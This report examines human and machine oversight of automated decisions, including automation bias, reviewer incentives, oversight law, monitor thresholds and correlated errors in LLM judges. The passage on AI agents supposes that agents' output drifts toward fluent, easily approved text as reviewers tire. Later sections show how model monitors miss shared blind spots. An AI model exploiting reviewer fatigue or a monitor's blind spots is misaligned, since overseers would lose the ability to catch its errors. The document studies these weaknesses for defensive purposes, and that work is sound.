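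*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 correct readings to 14. Very experienced readers scored 19 both times, so the software did not seem to mislead them, though the groups are too small to show that experience gives full protection.

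Explanations of the machine's answer can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Green cites other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, including explanations that had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

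Reviewers who often disagree with the machine do not necessarily make better decisions. According to Green, American judges regularly depart from the risk scores they receive for defendants awaiting trial, often to detain people the tool would have released. They also tend to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A benefits agency that judged its caseworkers by how often they overruled the software could not tell good corrections from new mistakes.

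Reviewers catch some errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many erroneous scores. One likely reason is that these staff had details from the person who reported the case, while the score came from existing records. A caseworker who sees only the data that the software used is much less likely to notice when the score is wrong.

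### Rare errors and the cost of attention

A reviewer's effort makes a difference less often when the software is more reliable. Sterz and colleagues note that it can be rational for people to turn to other tasks when a system performs well, and that people can learn to be careless after a long run without bad consequences.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, treats human checking as a problem of pay. Checking takes effort, and if the software almost never fails, most of that effort goes into confirming correct answers. An employer who wants consistent checking has to reward it enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the reward needed rises sharply as errors become rarer.

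For example, suppose a caseworker values the effort of reading a file carefully at £1, and the agency's only sanction is to withhold the fee for a file if a missed error later comes to light. If 2 per cent of files are wrong, a caseworker who approves everything unread loses one fee in fifty, so careful reading is worth the effort only if the fee is at least £50. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.2 per cent, the fee must be at least £500. Real agencies can also dismiss people, and many caseworkers take pride in their work, but Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms alone can keep reviewers attentive when the machine rarely fails.

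In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, a rational organisation may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. A benefits agency would find that last choice hard to defend to the claimants who suffered the extra errors. Bastani and Cachon prefer software that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, so that people know where to look. Their argument is about incentives, and Wharton reports no measurements of how real reviewers respond to different pay rates.

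### Workload, targets and fear of overruling

A caseworker with a quota of 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each. If a proper reading takes five minutes, the agency's quota rules one out for most files.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a person's group but little power to do so in practice. The EDPS reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

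Reviewers may also fear being blamed if they overrule the software and turn out to be wrong, whereas they can blame the software if they follow its wrong advice. Paperwork can strengthen this fear. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after every override may keep quiet when they doubt they could justify overriding. But people who expect to explain their decisions may also pay closer attention. An agency could ask for a short reason for approvals as well as overrides, so that disagreeing with the software requires no extra paperwork, but this would take more of the caseworkers' time.

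An employer's goals can influence reviewers as much as its rules do. According to the EDPS, staff in the Robodebt scheme in theory had the power and understanding to stop faulty debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where a manager must both hire the strongest candidates and prevent unfairness. If fairness requires interviewing people whom the software ranks lower, the manager has a reason not to change the ranking.

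The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals resist biased advice. As the EDPS describes the experiment, 1,400 professionals took part in hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and some without. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or implied.

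This is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to remove discrimination. They may fail partly because unfair treatment of a group is hard to see in a single application. But the researchers also interviewed professionals and ran workshops, and the preference for the company's interests suggests that better information would not have been enough.

### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator also gets less practice at the job, so becomes less able to take over when the system fails.

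*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 paper by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, offers some of the first clinical evidence of doctors losing skill after using modern AI. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

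A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, because doctors can remove an adenoma only if they find it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference. The comparison also covered only a few months, so it does not show whether the loss would grow or whether practice without the software would reverse it.

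Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is more serious with AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because the reviewer has to approve one request after another while following a long stream of plans and actions, often produced faster than anyone can read.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system has done well, and may train later versions on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and the loop remains a hypothesis. They answer the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to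 search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the person to authorise what it does.

The benefits agency's caseworkers could also lose skill because they see only files that the machine monitor has flagged as suspicious. After a few years, they may have little idea what an ordinary, correct claim looks like, and new recruits may never learn.

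### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on, and that the promise of human review makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

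*State v. Loomis* (2016) is one of Green's main examples. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds the reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no use for it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

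Green also argues that human review shifts blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the investigators partly responsible, but he thinks the people who supplied and adopted such a system bore more of the responsibility.

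Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none depends on what the organisation would have done without one. Suppose the benefits agency would refuse to run unchecked software that makes more than 2,000 errors a month. It then hires enough caseworkers to read every file and, reassured by their presence, buys cheaper software that makes 3,000 errors. If the caseworkers catch 30 per cent, 2,100 errors remain, which is more than the agency would have tolerated with no caseworkers. If it had kept to its limit of 2,000, the same caseworkers would have left at most 1,400. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of review changes which software an agency buys, and he offers court rulings and official statements as evidence that it sometimes does.

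He proposes that governments adopt *institutional oversight* rather than remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone. The agency must first justify the algorithm in writing, and the public or an elected body must then review and approve the justification before the agency may use the algorithm.

In the written justification, the agency first shows that society should not ban this use of an algorithm outright, as Green thinks it should ban police facial recognition. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Adding up a claimant's income needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it alone. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment needs a lot, so a person should make decisions like that, with an algorithm's help only if the algorithm is trustworthy and rigorous research shows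 that it improves the result.

When people and software work together, the agency also has to show that the people can do their part. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, which is cheap and quick, and then with the agency's own staff. Monitoring continues after launch. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any proposed surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

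Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency's leaders, who choose the software, the staffing and the deadlines. But councillors can also rubber-stamp. They may have less time for a technical report than a caseworker has for a file, and an agency that wants its software approved will choose which experiments to run. Even after approval, the agency would still need somebody to find and correct wrong refusals in individual cases. The proposal is therefore best understood as a condition to be met before the agency counts human reviewers as a safeguard.

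### Remedies and the evidence for them

Green accepts that better training and design could improve human review, but says it is an open question how much. Researchers have tested some remedies, while others are sensible but untested.

**Training.** Sterz and colleagues report that reviewers who practise on examples of the software's errors can become better at spotting such errors later. General warnings do less, and Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. This suggests that practice on real misread payslips would help the benefits agency's reviewers more than a lecture about trusting computers too much.

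The caseworker can be required to record a decision before seeing the software's answer, so that the answer doesn't become the starting point. Experiments support this. Green concludes that it can improve joint decisions, and Sterz and colleagues say that thinking first seems to partly counter the influence of the machine's answer, though people accept the system less readily. It also takes time, because the caseworker has to do the full assessment. In the benefits agency it would work imperfectly, because the caseworker would know that the monitor had flagged every file they received as suspicious. To obscure this, the agency could mix in some files that the monitor had passed.

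**Planted test cases.** The agency puts files with known errors among the real ones and counts how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent. Planting also changes the incentives. In the example of the £500 fee, planting enough files to make 5 per cent of all files wrong would cut the necessary fee to £20 and keep it there however reliable the software became. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The method measures vigilance well, but only for the errors somebody thought to plant, and the agency must make sure no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

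Mitchell and colleagues list many further measures for developers and employers. Staff would rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills. Employers would drop output targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. These ideas draw on older research into automation and fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures together. They present two of the measures as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other checks whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

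Some of these measures involve monitoring the reviewers. If reading time falls while the approval rate stays the same, it may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But Mitchell and colleagues admit that employers could use such data to assess performance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measurement. A caseworker who knows that the agency records reading time can leave a file open without reading it.

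Of the conditions for good review, the motive to review well is the hardest to create by technical means. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines design workshops with research on what makes jobs satisfying, suggests that people are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work motivating and their contribution meaningful. That is plausible, but a more pleasant interface would not have protected a Polish adviser from a manager who banned overrides.

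### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

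Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Wilson and colleagues complain that people may lose the protection altogether if a human is involved in the decision, however passively. The SCHUFA judgment narrows that gap, because a credit score remains covered by Article 22 when a bank employee merely follows it. The court also read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

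Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in it, so on paper, adding a token reviewer no longer exempts a decision from the rules. But organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so a British agency could automate a decision based on earnings much more freely than one based on a medical condition. Claimants who want a person to look at an automated decision will often have to ask, and many won't, for the same reasons they don't appeal.

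Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what reviewers need. It covers high-risk systems, including many used for benefits, hiring and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article in full.

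A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match would do the most damage. The rule's value also depends on the two checks being separate, because a second officer who sees that the first has already confirmed the match may make the same mistake.

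After the amendments of July 2026, these duties stand as follows in October 2026:

| Rule | Human review it requires | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Human intervention on request, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints | Yes |
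| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | No. It will apply from December 2027 to uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Two people separately verify a remote biometric match | No. It will apply from December 2027 |

Organisations have more than a year to prepare for Article 14, but they may find it hard to tell whether they comply. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check. The first is for an auditor with a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that somebody has told the reviewers about automation bias. This is inexpensive, but an agency could pass this check while its caseworkers still approved wrong refusals, because people who know about a bias can still have it. The second is to have reviewers work with the system for a set time and measure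 how many errors they detect and correct.

Such tests need specialists and money, which small organisations may not have, and results from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Unfairness is especially hard to test because people disagree about which decisions are unfair. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing where it gives no clear answer. For a benefits agency, whose files often have a verifiable correct answer, a test with planted errors is probably affordable and would reveal much more than a record of completed training.

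## What machine monitors catch and miss

A machine monitor is software that checks another system's inputs, outputs or behaviour and can block, flag or record them. Unlike a caseworker, it doesn't get tired after a few hundred files. But it can only compare a decision with the standard people give it, using the data they connect to it. The five common kinds of monitor differ mainly in that standard, which may be a written limit, an earlier period, another group of people, the usual pattern across cases or the output of a second model.

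### Fixed limits and validation rules

The simplest monitor compares one or a few values with limits that a person has set. In the benefits agency, programmers might require that a date of birth is not in the future and that a monthly payment is no higher than £3,000. The software checks every claim against these rules, and a breach triggers a fixed response, which may be a hard block (an automatic stop that the user cannot override) or a soft block (a warning that the user can override).

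Such rules work well against impossible or extreme values. They also help with accountability, because a log can show which rule stopped a payment and an outsider can read the rule. They cannot detect a wrong value that falls within the limits. If the software misreads a payslip of £420 as £920, the claim passes because both figures are plausible wages. The rules also cover only the mistakes that somebody anticipated.

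*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes an "uncertainty gate" for decision software. The software calculates how uncertain each answer is, and if the figure exceeds a threshold, the case goes to a person or to a safe default. The gate helps with borderline claims, but it doesn't stop a wrong answer that has a low uncertainty figure.

### Detectors of change

Software that worked well at launch can get worse because the claims change. To detect this, the agency picks a reference period, such as the three months after a successful audit, and summarises the claims it received then. The detector calculates the same figures for each new week. If the agency has set the alarm at a change of five percentage points, the detector sends an alert when claims with irregular earnings rise from 10 to 16 per cent of the total. This doesn't require knowing which decisions were right, so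 the detector can send an alert within days.

But this alert only means that the claims have changed, and the software may handle the new ones well. To find out whether its decisions have got worse, the agency has to compare error rates, and the checked files it needs for this arrive weeks later. Small changes are also hard to distinguish from chance. The agency's monthly quality sample contains 20 errors on average, but the number normally varies between about 11 and 29. If the true error rate rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, another 500 claimants a month would get a wrong decision, but the sample would typically contain 25 errors, which is within the normal range.

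A detector of change also misses any fault that has existed since launch, because the reference period contains the same fault.

### Checks for unequal treatment

A statistical check for unequal treatment compares groups of people on a measure of error. The agency chooses the groups, the measure and the largest gap it will accept. In Basir's example of a lender, the measure is the false-negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the software turns down. If the rates of any two groups differ by more than a set amount, Basir wants that to trigger escalation or a return to an earlier version of the system.

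For the benefits agency, the equivalent is the share of entitled claimants whom the software refuses. Suppose the agency accepts a gap of up to two percentage points between groups. Reviewers find that the software refused 1 per cent of entitled claimants who applied in English and 4 per cent of those who sent translated documents. The gap is three points, so the check raises an alert.

The check needs enough files from each group. If the reviewers looked at only 50 entitled claimants with translated documents, 4 per cent is two people, and two errors could easily be chance. The check also needs a record of who belongs to which group, so an agency that doesn't record disability cannot compare disabled claimants with others. Because the check measures differences between groups, it raises no alarm if the software wrongly refuses 20 per cent of every group. The result may also depend on which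 definition of fairness somebody chose, as with the American model that predicted reoffending.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector looks for cases that are unlike the rest. Developers train it on many past decisions to learn which incomes, rents, family sizes and payments usually occur together. It then scores each new decision by how far it departs from these patterns and flags the highest scores. It can catch errors that nobody foresaw, because a single person receiving the payment for a family of seven would stand out even if every figure on the file was within its limits.

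Unusual decisions are often right, however. A claimant with three part-time jobs and a foster child may set off the detector every month. If a flag delays the payment, people with complicated lives will wait longest for their money. The detector can also miss a common mistake, because it looks normal. If the software has misread the payslips of the region's largest employer for two years, the decisions that the detector treats as normal include thousands based on those misreadings.

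### A second model as judge

The most flexible monitor is a second model, often a large language model, that judges the first one's work. The agency gives it the claim, the decision and instructions about what makes a decision right. It returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with an explanation, and a bad result triggers a flag. Unlike a payment ceiling, it can process a letter in which a claimant explains that a deposit was a loan from her sister.

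A machine monitor's usefulness depends heavily on what the agency gives it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judging models that received source documents with ones that did not. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty answers and on sound ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the documents scored 0.587, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775. Stronger models made little difference when the documents were missing, with three tiers of judge scoring 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587. An agency that gives its second model the extracted income figure but not the payslip should not expect it to detect that the payslip was misread.

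### False alarms and base rates

The agency makes 98,000 right decisions and 2,000 wrong ones a month. Suppose that its monitor catches 80 per cent of the wrong decisions and falsely flags 5 per cent of the right ones. Each month it would flag 1,600 wrong decisions and 4,900 right ones, because right decisions are so much more common.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
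| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, about 25 per cent, are real errors, and the monitor still misses 400 wrong decisions. Most flags are false alarms because wrong decisions are rare, which is known as a low base rate. If better software cut wrong decisions to 200 a month, the same monitor would raise 5,150 flags, of which only 160, about 3 per cent, would be real.

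The flags are still useful. A flagged file has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 2 per cent for a randomly chosen file and 0.4 per cent for an unflagged one. At five minutes a file, caseworkers can read the flagged files in about 540 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all of them. However, the checks delay payments to the 4,900 claimants whose flagged decisions were right.

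A supplier could advertise this monitor as 94.7 per cent accurate, because it classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 decisions correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. An agency should therefore ask for separate rates of misses and false alarms, and apply them to its own number of right and wrong decisions.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors score each decision and flag those above a threshold that somebody sets. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more wrong decisions but also flags more right ones. The invented figures below show what this could mean for the agency each month.

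| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are real errors | Hours to read the flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 51% | 165 |
| Medium | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% | 542 |
| Low | 1,900 | 100 | 19,600 | 9% | 1,792 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches another 600 errors and takes about 38 minutes of reading for each. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 300, but takes more than four hours for each. Four hours is a lot of work to correct a £10 overpayment but very little if a family would otherwise lose its rent money, so the agency could reasonably set a lower threshold for refusals than for overpayments.

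To reduce both misses and false alarms, the agency needs a better monitor or better information for the existing one, such as the original payslips. Changing the threshold can't reduce both at the same time.

### When two models make the same mistakes

The 80 per cent in the calculation is an average, and a monitor may do much worse on certain types of error. A second model may fail on the same claims as the first.

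Suppose the agency's software and a second model each answer yes or no to 100,000 claims, and each gets 2,000 wrong. The agency checks every claim on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2 per cent of 2 per cent of the claims, so 40 errors get through. If they share half of their errors, 1,000 get through. The two models would agree on about 96 per cent of claims if their errors were independent and 98 per cent if they shared half, so the agreement rate would hardly reveal the problem.

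Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity that corrects for this. It is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On CAPA, two independent models score 0, and two identical models that are certain of their answers score 1. The agency's two models that share half their errors score (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. On questions with several options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

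Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam-style questions. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once by picking from a list of options and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. They tended to give higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

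Some of those higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained between similarity and marks. One Qwen judge passed 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41. Across 130 models, they also found that more accurate models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They had no way to make a model less similar without making it worse, so they could not establish that similarity causes the generous marks.

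When a model judges another model's answers, it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. A judge can also raise a false alarm by marking a right answer as wrong because its own answer differs.

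Random choice is a low standard for comparison, though, because some wrong answers tempt almost everybody. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Among 18 models from six families, they still found pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected. A model acting as judge also tended to endorse another model's wrong answers more when the two shared failures more strongly, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Kuai and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possible reasons, but their analysis does not identify the cause. For an agency, the cause matters less than the number of shared errors, because an error that both models make does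 as much harm whether it comes from a confusing payslip or a flaw in their common training data.

Models might also appear to share errors because the answer key is wrong and the models are right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers in the key changed the models' average error by only about 5 per cent, so mistakes in the key were not the main explanation.

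### Whether more models or different models help

Newer and better models can still make the same mistakes as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

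Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For those three models, the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models had a correlation of only 0.21 but were equivalent to just 3.5 independent ones. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

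A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same option and outvoted the correct answer.

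A monitor with a different design may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They tested both on material that people had already graded, such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that independent errors would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if Jev handled the clear cases and a language model took the uncertain ones. This would save money, but even with ideal thresholds it would be at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

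There is some evidence that adding a different model can help find errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test on 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a language model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7 per cent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the other company's model found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

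In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as leading models from one company, so the supplier is a poor guide to how different two models are. Adding five small judges to six leading ones worked better, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three leading models from different companies.

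Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two texts share many patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. On ten separate sets of test questions, the pairs of models with the least in common averaged 0.086 on a score for shared failure above chance, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not by themselves help predict shared failure, since the pairs at the two extremes scored 0.139 and 0.141.

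None of these experiments used benefit claims. The agency can get more relevant evidence by running a proposed second model on files in which its quality reviewers have already found errors. A year's quality samples would provide about 240 such files. If the second model approves 120 of them, it misses roughly half of the software's errors, even if it does well on exam questions.

### A wrong rule applied consistently

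Two systems can also share an error because people gave both the same wrong rule. Suppose the law grants the benefit for any month in which a person earns less than £1,000, but the agency instructs its programmers to use average monthly earnings over the past twelve months. A builder earned £3,000 a month for six months, then lost his job and earned nothing for the next six. He is entitled to this month's payment, but the software calculates his earnings as £1,500 a month and refuses him, as it does everyone in his position.

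The five monitors would probably find nothing wrong. The claim passes the validation rules because £1,500 is a valid income. The change detector compares this month's refusals with earlier ones that contain the same mistake, and the anomaly detector has a record of thousands of similar cases. If the agency uses a second model to check decisions against the specification, that model will confirm that £18,000 divided by twelve is £1,500. The check for unequal treatment might show that the software refuses seasonal workers unusually often, if the agency records which claimants are seasonal workers and compares refusal rates. But if the agency compares error rates and defines errors by the specification, it will count none of these refusals as errors.

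Suppose the rule causes 3,000 wrong refusals a month. The agency counts them among its 98,000 right decisions, so its reports show 2,000 errors when there are 5,000. The monitor is supposed to catch 80 per cent of errors, but it catches 1,600 of the 5,000, or 32 per cent. It will also flag about 150 of the 3,000 by chance, but a caseworker who follows the specification will dismiss those flags as false alarms.

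Testing the monitor won't help if the answers used in the test come from the same specification. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of language models. Mistakes in the answer keys of older tests reappeared in newer tests built from them, because people treated the old answers as settled. A model that repeats such a mistake gets a higher mark than one that answers correctly.

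To find a wrong rule, the agency needs a standard independent of the specification. A lawyer could compare the specification with the law, or reviewers could work out a few hundred entitlements from the law and the original payslips. The agency could also give the second model the text of the law instead of the specification. That might expose the contradiction, although the model could misinterpret the law. Once someone identifies the fault, software is very good at finding everyone it affected.

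### Who answers for the settings

People choose the payment ceiling, the reference period, the acceptable gap between groups, the threshold and the meaning of "wrong". Basir proposes that organisations turn their values into numerical limits that software can enforce, while governance bodies keep the final say over decisions with serious effects. His framework is conceptual, but this division of labour makes sense because data cannot establish how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Once a limit is in the code, though, staff may treat it as a technical fact and forget that somebody chose it.

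Suppose the agency's caseworkers fall behind, and a technician raises the threshold from medium to high. The monitor now misses 1,000 wrong decisions a month instead of 400, but it seems to have improved because flags drop from 6,500 a month to 1,980 and the share that are real errors doubles. Nobody considered the additional 600 claimants individually, and their files don't show that the medium threshold would have caught the mistakes. If a court asks why the agency missed these errors, the technician can truthfully reply that there weren't enough caseworkers to read the flags.

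The manager who controls the number of caseworkers should therefore approve the threshold and answer for it. Chaturvedi and colleagues want a written reason for each threshold, and this should also record the previous setting and how many misses and false alarms the manager expects. Someone else should define what counts as an error, and that person needs the authority to interpret what the law entitles claimants to. They should not work for the supplier or for the team that the agency judges by its error rate, since both benefit from a definition that leaves errors out.

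## How layers combine, with a worked calculation

The benefits agency's monitor misses 20 per cent of wrong decisions. Suppose its caseworkers would miss 30 per cent if they read the same files. The number of errors that get past both checks depends on these two rates, on whether the checks tend to miss the same errors, and on whether the caseworkers see every file or only those the monitor flags.

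### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which *Patient safety in dentistry* dates to 1990. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, and harm follows only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Reason traced the holes to two kinds of failure. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes active failures as errors or violations by frontline workers, and latent failures as weaknesses that managers or designers create. If a caseworker overlooks a payslip when a quota gives her two minutes to read it, her oversight is an active failure and the quota is a latent one.

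*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version of the model in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. This implies that the layers fail independently, so a hole in one slice does not change the chance of a hole in the next. On that assumption, extra layers are very effective. Three checks that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss only 0.8 per cent.

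Latent failures undermine the assumption that layers fail independently. When the agency's managers put the wrong income rule into the specification, they introduced the same error into the software, the monitor and the caseworkers' instructions. This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. Reason's account of latent failures allows for this, but somebody who remembers only his Swiss cheese picture may conclude that adding another layer will help.

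### When two checks miss the same errors

If the first check misses a share *a* of errors, the second misses a share *b*, and the two are independent, then:

both miss = a × b

For the monitor and the caseworkers, that is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Of the agency's 2,000 wrong decisions a month, 120 would get past both. If the misses are correlated, the formula needs a second term:

both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

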